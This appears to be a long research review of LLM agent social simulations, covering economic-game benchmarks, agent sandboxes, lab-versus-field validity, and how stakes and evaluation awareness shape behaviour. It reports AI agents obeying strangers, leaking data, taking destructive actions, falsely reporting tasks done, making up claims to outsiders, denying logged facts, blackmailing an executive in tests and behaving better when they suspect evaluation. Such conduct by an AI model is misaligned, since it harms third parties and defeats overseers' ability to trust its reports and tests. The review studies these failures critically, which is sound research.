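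The benchmark also let players pay to take points away from each other, an option that raised contributions in a well-known human experiment. With this option, four of the nine models that could be compared contributed significantly *less* in the final round, by as much as 53 percentage points. The models that spent most on punishment tended to have the largest falls. Several models had already been contributing nearly everything, which left little room for a rise but doesn't explain a fall.

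Agents also often failed to respond to changed payoffs. In one version of the ultimatum game, players received 40 points for rejecting an offer, so they should have rejected anything lower. Only R1-Distill, the one model trained to reason before answering, reliably did so. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including 10 points.

These results are weak evidence about the strongest current models, since all twelve models tested were small and Bin Tareaf switched off the optional reasoning of the Qwen3 models. The human data come mostly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel, so a model that fails to match these data might still resemble people elsewhere.

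### Good forecasts of individuals

The best evidence for the method comes from studies of individuals. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. After an adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4 scored 91% and laypeople 84%. Expert forecasts, where available, were about as good as GPT-4's.

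Anthis and colleagues describe the 91% both as a share of the variation between results and as a correlation. If it is a correlation of 0.91, GPT-4 accounted for about 83% of the variation ($0.91^2$). A correlation is also unaffected by errors that inflate every effect by the same factor. If three campaigns change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is twice the true value.

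Simulations can get the size of an effect wrong. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes a simulation of Reddit in which agents followed an early like or dislike more strongly than people do.

Hewitt's test also prompted GPT-4 to predict how people would respond, not to play one of them, and no agents interacted. The test is good evidence that a model has learned a lot about how people respond in experiments, but much weaker evidence that a thousand role-playing agents would behave as a group the way a thousand people do.

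In a later project that comes closer to role-play, Park and colleagues gave agents the transcripts of long interviews with 1,052 people. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents predicted these people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the agents would get 68% right. But Bin Tareaf notes that these agents did worse in economic games where players interact.

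Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations for pilot studies and for exploring ideas, where a false lead does little harm. Bin Tareaf reaches a similar conclusion from much less favourable results, so the two sides disagree more about the method's potential than about its present uses.

### Can better methods answer the critics?

Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies that used interacting language-model agents to represent people. Many relied on subjective judgements of whether the agents seemed believable, and even the most rigorous checks did not establish that the results were accurate enough for their intended purpose. Older simulations had the same weakness. Language models make the agents more lifelike but the simulation harder to check, because the same input can produce different outputs and nobody can read the rule that produces them.

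Anthis and colleagues reply that researchers can test simulations on results that can't have been in a model's training data, such as those from experiments that finish after its training. They also recommend preregistering a simulation's predictions alongside forecasts by human experts. This would be a convincing test, but they had not yet seen anyone do it.

Another objection is that agents are too much alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that models may reproduce a biased "average" and neglect marginalised groups, and that adding more varied agents could change the outcome. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent much richer personal material, as Park did with interviews. Those interviews reduced the differences in accuracy between demographic groups. Anthis and colleagues also suggest asking a model for the whole range of human answers at once,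 but early tests produced poor results.

Training models as helpful assistants may also make agents too nice, as it apparently did in Smallville. Anthis and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 was more trusting than people. A simulated chatroom would probably be politer than a real one for the same reason. Using base models, which have not had this training, might help, but a comparison by Lyman and colleagues gave mixed results.

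The benchmark results suggest that no simple correction for niceness would work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, ten of the twelve models cooperated more than people do, and the other two almost never cooperated. Qwen3-8B always cooperated in that game and contributed everything in the public goods game, but offered only 22% in the ultimatum game, well below the human average.

A simulation may also leave out the part of society that an intervention would change. Li and Tao point out that many policies work through what people see, what they can do and what it costs them. For example, if a social network shows a false story to fewer users, a simulation in which agents just exchange messages can represent the change only as an extra instruction in the prompt. Li and Tao propose modeling the ranking system, the rules and the resources explicitly. This makes the simulation more useful but gives researchers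 more parts to check against reality.

Sociologists often use simulations to learn how individual behaviour produces a group pattern. The hardest objection to answer is that different causes can produce the same pattern. In the benchmark's naming game, six models settled on a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect one. But every agent's prompt listed the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, five of these models needed 75 to 129 interactions. The fast agreement, which looked like very efficient coordination, had come partly from the order of the names in the prompt.

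Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that models may imitate people through quite different internal processes. They think some fields, such as macroeconomics, need little detail about individual minds, and that research into how models work may eventually reveal the differences. This is a reasonable defence of using simulations for forecasting, but for now it doesn't help a sociologist who wants to know *why* a group of people behaves as it does.

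### Did agents reinvent the Chinese village?

The sociologist Fei Xiaotong described rural Chinese society as circles of obligation around each person, who owes most to close family, less to acquaintances and least to strangers. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, report that this pattern emerged among language-model agents without any rules specific to Chinese culture.

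The simulation had two families of six agents, plus six agents without relatives. In each of 30 rounds, agents formed communities, discussed who should produce which of three goods, chose their own work and shared the output. They then judged each other's behaviour and updated their ratings, from 1 to 5, of how close they were to every other agent. When all agents had equal skills, 34.2% of work proposals stayed within a family, and only 6.9% went from one family to the other.

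The researchers built in part of this order by presetting family membership, the initial closeness ratings and a "kinship protection floor". Closer agents were more likely to end up in the same community, and agents negotiated only within their community, so the design encouraged relatives to work together.

Ji and colleagues also found that authority went to agents who made many proposals. This is partly because their measure of authority gives a score of zero to any agent that proposes nothing to others.

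Training text could explain much of the rest. The prompts told agents which family they belonged to, and the models' training data presumably included a vast amount about what relatives owe each other. It may have included Fei's work too. Ji and colleagues mainly argue against a different explanation, that training had made the models uniformly cooperative. Their evidence is that agents favoured their own family over the other one, and that removing the steps for emotional and moral judgement weakened the pattern. But a model can also learn family favouritism from text, and its answers to moral questions depend on training. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out this influence.

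The patterns were also similar across three models, but models that learn from similar text could share the same assumptions about families. The models didn't fully agree, either. Close ties helped keep GPT-4o-mini agents working for their community after bad rounds, but the comparison between models shows no such benefit for DeepSeek-V3 or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For several other measures, the paper lists identical values for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, some to three decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

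A better test would separate the word "family" from the starting conditions. Researchers could run one version that keeps the closeness ratings but calls the families "red team" and "blue team", and another that keeps the word "family" but starts everyone equally close. If the order depended on the word and not the ratings, it probably came from training text.

Ji and colleagues want to show that general social mechanisms can produce Fei's order without a particular culture. This is hard to show with agents already trained on text about that culture. A simulation that draws on what people have written about families might still predict how real families behave.

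### When a poor match to people matters less

If simulated agents don't behave like people, that undermines claims about human society, but it doesn't by itself undermine claims about AI populations. For example, if agents react to punishment in the opposite way from people, a government shouldn't use them to design fines, but a company that plans to let its own agents penalise each other should still take the result seriously.

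The company would still have to test its own models, since average cooperation in the benchmark's Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 0% to 100% across models. Human data become relevant again if the claim includes people, such as how customers would respond when negotiating with the company's agents.

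## What is gained and lost between control and realism?

Researchers often judge simulated people against results from laboratory games, but economists disagree about how well those games describe people outside the laboratory. The same question arises for populations of AI agents. An environment designed by researchers is a kind of laboratory, while a sandbox driven by its participants is closer to what economists call the field, where people act for their own reasons.

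### The baseball card dealers

*What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (Levitt and List, 2007) describes an experiment that List ran with sports-card dealers. In the laboratory, buyers offered different prices and dealers chose which card to hand over. Small flaws that an untrained buyer can't see make a big difference to a card's value, so a dealer could take a high price and give a poor card. Still, buyers who offered more generally got better cards.

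List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know that anyone was recording them. The dealers gave good value only when their reputation depended on it. When they thought the buyer couldn't have the card graded, or was unlikely to come back, there was little relationship between price and quality.

Levitt and List explain the difference with a simple model of what a person $i$ gains from an action $a$:

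$$U_i(a,v,n,s) = M_i(a,v,n,s) + W_i(a,v)$$

Here $W$ is the effect on the person's wealth, $M$ is the moral gain or loss, $v$ is the stakes, $n$ is the strength of the social norm against the action, and $s$ is how closely others are watching. A dealer who passes off a poor card gains wealth but suffers a moral loss, which is larger when an experimenter is watching. The model therefore predicts that people will often look more generous in the laboratory than they are elsewhere. It can also predict the opposite, since people may be kinder to family and friends than to the anonymous strangers in most experiments.

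The available actions also affect the results. In the usual dictator game, people who receive $10 often share some of it with a stranger. When the rules also let them take up to $10 from the stranger, they give little. In the usual game, giving nothing is the meanest possible choice, so some people may give only to avoid looking mean. The crime totals in Emergence World similarly depended on the available actions.

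Short experiments can also mislead. In one real job, workers who received a gift from their employer worked harder than other workers for the first few hours, but the difference disappeared over the following days.

### Is a card show more real than a laboratory?

Falk and Heckman (2009), in *Lab Experiments Are a Major Source of Knowledge in the Social Sciences*, reply that "realism" is the wrong way to compare the two. They write any outcome as

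$$Y = f(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_N)$$

where $X_1$ is the factor under study and the other $X$s are everything else that affects the outcome. A laboratory fixes those other factors at one set of values, and a card show has another. Someone who wants to know about an office can't assume that the card show is the better guide just because it isn't a laboratory.

A result carries over unchanged only if $X_1$ has the same effect whatever the other factors are. Suppose that agents in one population can easily hide a theft, and that mixing models from different makers raises the share of agents that steal by eight percentage points, from 2% to 10%. In another population, where software announces every theft, mixing raises the share by one point, from 1% to 2%. Both results are correct, so a company needs to know which population its own system resembles.

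Falk and Heckman also point out that researchers can study many of the supposed defects of laboratory experiments in the laboratory. Levitt and List draw some of their evidence from such work. In one dictator game, 46% of people gave away at least $3 of their $10 under normal conditions, but only 16% did when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. Levitt and List note that other studies cast doubt on this result. The evidence on stakes is mixed. Raising the sum from $10 to $100 halved the median share offered in one experiment, but in another, people still repaid generosity when the payments were worth three months' income.

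The psychologist Douglas Mook had made a more radical defence in 1983, arguing that many experiments aren't meant to generalise at all. An artificial experiment can test what a theory predicts for the laboratory, or show that something *can* occur even if it rarely does. The naming game fits this description, since its hidden group bias is interesting even though it doesn't matter in itself whether agents prefer Q or M.

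Levitt and List partly accept this, saying that generalisability may not matter in a first test of a general theory. The defence no longer applies when researchers go from claiming that something can happen to predicting how often it will happen in deployed systems. They then need either a setting that resembles the deployment or a tested theory of how the two differ.

### Do control and realism have to conflict?

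The card show had a good deal of both control and realism. Dealers were in their own market, but List decided what prices the buyers would offer. Such field experiments bring random assignment into an everyday setting and require control over only one factor. Levitt and List recommend them as a bridge between the two approaches.

An open network for agents could work the same way. Moltbook's operator could randomly send half of the agents a version of the site's instructions without the advice to upvote generously. Researchers wouldn't need to know what owners had told their agents, because random assignment would, on average, balance those instructions across the two halves. The halves would affect each other, as at Edge Esmeralda, but assigning whole communities instead of individual agents would reduce this if few agents posted in more than one community.

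Realism also has more than one meaning. *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982) argues that whether a laboratory result generalises depends on what the setting means to its subjects, not on how closely it resembles everyday life. By that standard, New York's live weather adds little realism to Emergence World if the agents treat the town as a game.

Control and realism don't always conflict, but some conflict is hard to avoid. Researchers can't restart an open network from the same state, because its participants remember what happened. They also can't choose everything an adversary does and still expect the adversary to surprise them.

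| | Researcher-designed environment | Participant-driven sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Researchers can assign models, roles and rules by lottery | Possible for whatever the operator controls, such as the site's instructions |
| Attribution | Researchers know every instruction and can change one at a time | Owners' private instructions may explain the result |
| Repeatability | Many runs from the same start, while the model remains available | One history, with changing participants and models |
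| Variety of agents and adversaries | Only those the designers include | Many models, set-ups and motives |
| Unforeseen behaviour | Possible within the actions on offer | More likely, since participants can bring new tools and aims |
| Cost | Researchers pay for every run | Participants may pay for their agents, but organisers pay for hosting, support and analysis |
| Selection of participants | Researchers choose the models and personas | People choose to join, and enthusiasts are more likely to |
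| Risk to outsiders | Low if agents can't reach anything outside | Higher, because agents may contact or mislead people who never joined |

### AI Village: assigned goals on the real internet

AI Village lies between the two designs. Its organisers choose the agents and usually the goals, but the agents use real computers, email and the internet. According to Kozobarich, the project began with four agents running for two hours a day and now has 27 running for eight hours. Each goal lasts one to three weeks. After every 40 actions, an agent must decide what to add to its memory file, and its next session starts from that file.

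AI Digest's history of the project, whose summaries were written by a Claude model and may contain mistakes, shows modest results up to November 2025. The first agents raised $1,984 for charity in 38 days. Another group had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They made up a list of 93 email addresses, but eventually held a park event that about 25 people attended. When the agents had to run an experiment on human subjects, they collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then discovered that they had never set up the conditions they meant to compare.

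Agents often blame software for their own mistakes, and in one week nobody could reproduce 48% of the bugs they reported. They also tend to prepare so much that they neglect the task itself. Kozobarich describes how a proposal for a scavenger hunt grew within five minutes into a worldwide project with buried time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made sense given the previous one, and the agents kept praising each other's ideas.

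Kozobarich argues that many of these failures arise from agents working together and would not disappear with better models. This is plausible for the scavenger hunt, but a single agent can also over-plan, and the Village has no single-agent comparison to rule that out. The organisers could give the same goal to one agent working alone and to a group, allow both the same total number of actions, and repeat this for several goals. This would isolate the effect of working in a group while still letting the agents use the real internet.

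### Agents of Chaos: twenty researchers against six agents

Another intermediate design adds people who try to cause failures. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents. Each had its own isolated virtual machine, an email account and a lasting memory, and could run commands and edit its own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers made ordinary requests of the agents or tried to manipulate them.

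The agents obeyed strangers, disclosed private information and took destructive actions out of proportion to the request. In several cases they reported that a task was complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. They also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. The project website for *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) lists ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behaviour. In one of the safe examples, an agent noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to it and to another agent. It warned the other agent, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy without being told to.

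Shapira and colleagues say they wanted to establish that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur, so ten against six is not a failure rate. Their aim is close to the one Mook defended, showing what can happen, but they used more realistic tools. The testers were experts who spent two weeks trying to break the agents, so an ordinary owner might see far fewer failures, while a determined criminal with more time might find more.

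*Conversable Complexity* (2026) presents the study as an example of adaptive collective behaviour, in which agents change through their memory files while the underlying model stays the same. That reading seems generous, because Shapira and colleagues report that people initiated most of the agents' actions, and many of the case studies involve one agent and one person. The agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work unprompted. But the tools were faulty and the team upgraded the software partway through, so it is hard to tell whether the agents lacked initiative or the tools failed.

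An open setting doesn't have to be as opaque as Moltbook. The memory files help with attribution because researchers can read what an agent wrote down after an incident and see whether it used the note later. They have also published the conversation logs, so outsiders can check who asked for what.

### People who never agreed to take part

Agents with real email accounts can affect people who know nothing about the experiment. According to AI Digest's history, the Village agents sent more than 120 marketing emails for a puzzle game and contacted over 50 non-governmental organisations about a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits.

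One of the organisations, Heifer International, sent a polite and probably automated rejection. Kozobarich reports that the agents treated the reply as proof of the tool's value and saved that interpretation to memory for use in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. AI Digest wrote in its summary that the agents received no responses, so the summary is a poor substitute for the full record. An organisation that believed the claim could have wasted time or relied on a tool that nobody had tested at that scale.

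The isolated machines in Agents of Chaos protected the researchers' files, but they didn't stop effects from spreading. One agent posted about an incident on Moltbook, and an agent outside the project put it on a list of "arrests". In another case, an impostor persuaded an agent to send a false alarm to its contacts.

Organisers can reduce these risks with some loss of realism. A person could approve every message to a stranger, which would be practical for a campaign of 120 emails. Researchers could still record what the agent tried to send, because its draft would be unchanged. Volunteers could play the charities and reply from test accounts, although their replies might differ from those of a busy office.

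Banning agents from contacting strangers is simpler but changes the behaviour under study. During a later fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the Village agents had rules against such contact and spent more effort on proving that the campaign was genuine than on finding donors. Kozobarich sees this as another example of their obsession with procedure, but the rules may also have left them with less useful work to do.

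### The case for letting groups form freely

Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* that researchers should study groups of agents with no assigned roles, relationships or objectives. Designing every interaction becomes impractical as populations grow to thousands or millions. They suggest that free interaction could also produce new ideas and norms that restrain bad behaviour.

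In one experiment, ten agents running on Claude 2.1 attended a "cocktail party" that lasted 30 rounds. In each round, agents could invite each other to talk, accept or refuse invitations, and leave a conversation when they liked. Over time they chose familiar partners more often, and the closest pairs' topics drifted away from what the rest of the group discussed.

Some of the agents then played a public goods game in pairs. Each player received $100 and chose how much to put into a pot, which grew by 30% and was split equally. Every dollar contributed therefore returned 65 cents to each player. Agents that had never talked to others contributed $72.50 on average, compared with $87.80 and $97 in two pairs from the party.

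After meeting a player who contributed nothing, the agents with no history cut their contributions from $72.50 to $34. Agents from the party cut theirs only from $100 to about $80 in one group and $87 in another. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that the party had created trust and norms that protect against bad behaviour.

The results fit that explanation, but the agents being compared also had different amounts of conversation in memory. Thirty rounds of friendly talk might make a model more generous even if the researchers had chosen all the partners. Trust between particular partners can't fully explain the results, because the pair that had never met contributed more than the pair that had talked often. A better control would give agents the same amount of conversation with randomly assigned partners. Researchers would also need to repeat the whole party, not just the game. Lai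 and colleagues did get consistent results with Claude 3 Opus.

The experiment is evidence that researchers can give agents freedom and still keep control. Lai and colleagues chose the model, the number of agents and the rules for invitations, and let the agents decide the rest. However, all the agents were copies of one model. Lai and colleagues list mixing models from different makers as an open problem, and warn that a clash of norms could lead to conflict or deception.

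### Would a rule against theft survive in a mixed group?

In a designed environment, researchers could give ten agents some credits and let them earn, donate or take credits, with a rule against taking without permission. Some groups would run only on model A, some only on model B, and some on five copies of each. Researchers would assign roles at random in every run, which avoids the overlap between roles and models in Emergence World. They would mainly compare how often A agents steal in mixed groups with how often they steal in A-only groups.

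If the A agents steal more in mixed groups, they may have picked up bad norms, or they may be retaliating. Another version could separate these explanations by running all ten agents on A and having software take credits from them as often as B agents did in the mixed groups. If the A agents still stole as much as they had in the mixed groups, retaliation would be enough to explain the change.

If the rule breaks down in 10% of single-model runs and 30% of mixed runs, researchers would need about 62 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible for a short game but demanding for a world like Emergence World, where it would mean running 124 towns for 15 days each.

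This design's weakness is that the researchers decide in advance what counts as theft. An agent may never use the "take" action but still get credits by lying about its needs, as some Claude agents did in Emergence World. AI Village would be better for finding such methods. Its organisers could give the agents a shared budget and a rule about spending it, then watch how agents from several makers interpret the rule. With only one village, though, they couldn't tell whether mixing agents from different makers caused any breach.

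The setup in Agents of Chaos couldn't answer the question about mixing, because the Kimi agents shared one chat server and the Claude agents another. Any difference between the two groups could also come from their owners or testers. The method would suit a test of whether an outsider can talk an agent into breaking the rule. A gathering like Lai's could start without any rule to show whether the agents create one.

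An open sandbox would add agents whose owners want them to steal, and perhaps methods no researcher had considered. But researchers would find it harder to separate the owners' motives from the models' behaviour, and might not know which model an agent runs on.

### From an odd episode to a controlled test

The designs are most useful in combination. Kozobarich describes an episode in AI Village that shows how an observation can lead to an experiment. During a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was one of them, then denied having done so. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but Sonnet kept denying it. Some agents couldn't find the message, and the one that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

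Possible causes include Sonnet's confidence, the growing agreement among the others and the difficulty of searching the chat. Kozobarich compares the episode with a controlled experiment on the "Mandela effect", a false memory that many people share. In that experiment, other agents presented persuasive but false evidence about checkable facts, and the agents under test later adopted the false claims as memories. This supports the idea that a group can override what an agent knows, but it doesn't explain why agents would doubt a log. A closer test would show agents the same chat and log, and vary only whether the saboteur denies the message.

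The same approach would work for theft. An agent on an open network might argue that unclaimed credits belong to nobody and withdraw some from a common fund, and several others might follow.

1. Save the messages, balances and actions up to the first withdrawals, and ask the owners for their instructions.
2. List the possible causes. The argument may have persuaded the others, they may have copied the first withdrawal, or their owners may have told them to take the money.
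3. Rebuild the fund in a closed environment, with the same messages and no owners, and check whether agents still empty it.
4. Run versions with the argument but no earlier withdrawal, with a withdrawal but no argument, and with neither. Then change which maker's model plays the first thief.
5. Use the results to choose a remedy, and test it on the open network by random assignment.

If the argument is the cause, the remedy might be a notice saying who the unclaimed credits belong to. The operator could display it on half of the network's common funds and compare withdrawals from the two halves. If the notice worked in the closed environment but not on the network, the reason would probably be something the closed version left out, and the owners' instructions would be the first thing to check.

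## Do models behave differently when they think nothing is at stake?

A closed copy of an open network leaves out real consequences as well as the owners' instructions. When its agents empty a common fund, nobody loses any money, and the agents may treat the simulation as a game. How much this matters depends on which stakes are meant. An action's *actual stakes*, the consequences it really has, can differ from its *believed stakes*, the consequences the agent expects. A simulation also has *written stakes*, the rewards and penalties in its rules, such as points, credits or a character's death.

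Researchers can raise the stakes stated in a prompt by adding three zeros to a number. To raise the stakes a model believes are real, they can make the setting more convincing, for example by filling an inbox with plausible emails. Neither change puts anyone at risk, which is why simulations are attractive for studying harm.

Agents can also suspect that they are in a simulation when their actions are real. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute report on agents that repeatedly reasoned this way while acting on the real internet.

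### What people do when the stakes change

Economists usually pay participants in their experiments, on the theory that people won't think hard about a choice when no money is at stake. But *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments and found that higher pay most often left average performance unchanged, though it usually reduced the variation. Pay helped most in judgement tasks where extra effort improves the answer.

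Very large sums can still change behaviour. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Andersen and colleagues had people in northeast India divide sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. As the sum grew, people became less likely to reject offers of the same low percentage, and at the highest stakes almost nobody rejected them. A game played for small sums would therefore overstate how often people give up a large sum to punish an unfair offer.

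An epidemic in the online game World of Warcraft had high stakes only within the game's fiction. In September 2005, a monster in one dungeon began casting a spell called Corrupted Blood, which drained a character's health and spread to anyone nearby. Players' animal companions carried it into crowded cities, where it quickly killed weaker characters. Some players fled, some tried to heal others, some came to look, and some spread the disease on purpose. The game's maker, Blizzard, eventually had to reset its servers and change the software.

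The epidemiologists Lofgren and Fefferman argued in 2007 that such outbreaks could show how people react to an epidemic, which mathematical modelers usually have to assume. But a dead character soon comes back to life, so players risk little by visiting an infected city out of curiosity. They do care about characters they have spent months building, so the comparison still has some value. The episode gives researchers reason to consider curiosity and malice as possible reactions to a real epidemic, but it is poor evidence of how common they would be.

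### Bigger numbers in the prompt

Language models respond to written stakes in ways that are hard to interpret. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player received a penalty of 10 and the other received none.

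The researchers multiplied all these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. The harshest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000, but the better choice did not change, so a player who cared only about the penalties would behave the same at every scale.

None of the models did. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its choices at one scale and 91% at another, while Claude Haiku 4.5 varied only between 37% and 45%. The direction of the change also differed between models. Most of the largest changes occurred at the low end of the scale, and there was no consistent pattern between the original penalties and the largest ones.

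At the two smallest scales, where every penalty was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more when the prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. This doesn't look like agents taking a game more seriously as more depends on it. The models may have been reacting to the decimals, but the experiment can't separate that from a reaction to the size of the penalties.

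Promises of money seem to affect models' behavior even less. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and offering a reward had no detectable effect on accuracy. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) removed the payment scheme from its prompts, which barely changed how consistent GPT's choices were. But when it multiplied the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000, Qwen's choices became substantially less consistent.

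Writing a large reward or the threat of death into a simulation may not make the agents behave as if more were at stake. It would be sensible to run the same simulation with stakes of several sizes, and to be suspicious of any result that appears at only one.

### When the model says the scenario is real

The best-known evidence on how believed stakes affect models' behavior comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which tested 16 models individually in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and learns that the executive who plans to replace it later that day is having an affair. The researchers wrote the emails to suggest that blackmail was the only way to prevent the replacement.

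Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, and in 96% when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. With neither the threat nor the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone.

The researchers then told Claude Opus 4 that it was in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and that it should consider which before acting. Out of 500 runs, it said the situation was real in 107 and a test in 324. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test.

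The difference is large, but the runs weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. They were grouped by whether the model called the situation real, and whatever led it to do so may also have led it to blackmail. For example, a model that reads the emails closely may both suspect a test, because the affair is too convenient, and recognise that blackmail is wrong. Or its reasoning may already lean towards blackmail, and it may call the situation real as part of the justification. Anthropic adds that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

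The same experiment also compared prompts with and without the notice, a difference the researchers controlled. Even if the model had blackmailed the executive in all 69 runs where it reached no conclusion, the overall rate with the notice would have been about 30%, compared with at least 86% without it. So raising the possibility of a test greatly reduced blackmail. But the notice may have made the model more cautious in general rather than changed what it believed.

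These rates describe models from 2025. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests.

### How often do models suspect a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or internal, that someone is testing it. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure it. Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test unprompted, or they can ask it to tell tests from real use. The second method measures what a model can recognise, which may be much more than it considers while working.

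Developers report such figures in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10–15% of behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. More recently, Claude Mythos behaved as if it recognised tests without any sign of this in its written reasoning. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

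How often current models voice suspicion depends heavily on the model and the scenario. When Lynch and colleagues ran one scenario 20 times with each of twelve models, Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced suspicion in 12 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in five. None of the others did so in more than two.

Better simulations may not solve this problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes that many of the dangers researchers test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model with this information could reasonably infer that it is being tested, however realistic the details are. For example, in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, which the company calls extremely contrived, an executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model can cancel the call to the emergency services.

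Writing higher stakes into a scenario can therefore make a model believe that less is at stake. An agent that suddenly controls whether somebody lives or dies has good reason to think that the scenario is fictional, while an agent that schedules meetings has little reason to think so.

### Changing the belief by experiment

The simplest way to change a model's belief about the stakes is to tell it that it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) did this in a task where a note about a donation could bias the model's answer, by starting every prompt with a statement that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. Almost all models then mentioned being tested more often and gave much less biased answers.

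This comparison is better than the one in the blackmail study because the researchers decided which prompts contained the statement. But telling a model that someone is examining its behaviour also hints that it should behave well, so the result could be partly a demand effect.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it behaved differently because it thought nothing was at stake. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* describes an experiment that gave a similar notice to eight models in 16,000 runs. For one of them, a Qwen3 model, mentioning the test in its reasoning at first seemed to explain a 22-percentage-point difference in behaviour, but the effect disappeared in a new, preregistered sample.

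Other researchers change the model's internal state instead of its instructions. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Heidari and colleagues compared the activations from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference gave them a direction, roughly from "test" to "real use".

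They then used this direction to distinguish real conversations from questions in an honesty test. In all six models, it scored above 0.7 at the best layer, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of this score may reflect other differences between everyday requests and test questions, such as subject and style.

The models rarely mentioned a test, and the internal signal hardly predicted when they would. But pushing the activations towards "test" made several models mention testing more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. So a log without any mention of testing is weak evidence that the agents took the setting to be real. The experiment measured only what models said about being tested, not whether they did less harm.

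The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card in which researchers suppressed internal features that become active when the model reads fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more.

This is some of the strongest evidence that suspecting a test makes a model look safer than it is, because the researchers changed the model's internal state without changing the scenario. But a feature that responds to suspicious content may also help the model recognise a scam or a dubious request, so suppressing it could increase misbehaviour even in a model that never suspected a test.

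Comparisons between versions of one model may have similar problems. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of the open model Olmo 3 that were trained on the same data. The work found that newer open models more often mention being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. A developer comparing two versions could mistake an increase in suspicion of being tested for an improvement in values.

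### Could a model misbehave because it suspects a test?

A model that suspects an artificial setting may also behave worse. It may conclude that it is in a story where an AI threatened with shutdown is supposed to fight back, or that the researchers are hoping for an interesting failure. A high rate of harmful behavior in the simulation would then overstate the danger in real use.

In some well-known experiments, models behaved badly when the prompt said that nobody was monitoring them and better when it said that somebody was. The usual interpretation is that the models hide bad intentions from their testers. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* that the models may instead know they are being tested in both cases and produce the difference the researchers are looking for.

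When models were told that they were in real use and asked whether this was an evaluation, they still answered yes in 15% to 55% of cases. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Models that reasoned before answering said yes more often than versions that didn't.

These results show that telling a model it is deployed may not convince it, but not that disbelief caused the misbehaviour. If a model thinks it is in a test 30% of the time, all the harmful answers could come from the other 70%. Baek and colleagues also measured suspicion with programming questions, so we don't know how suspicious the models were in the runs where they misbehaved.

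Their analysis of one open model's internal features gives the idea some further support. Telling the model in the prompt that the conversation was monitored increased features related to ratings more than features related to getting caught or protecting goals. A model influenced by how it expects to be rated might behave well or badly, depending on what it predicts the examiner wants.

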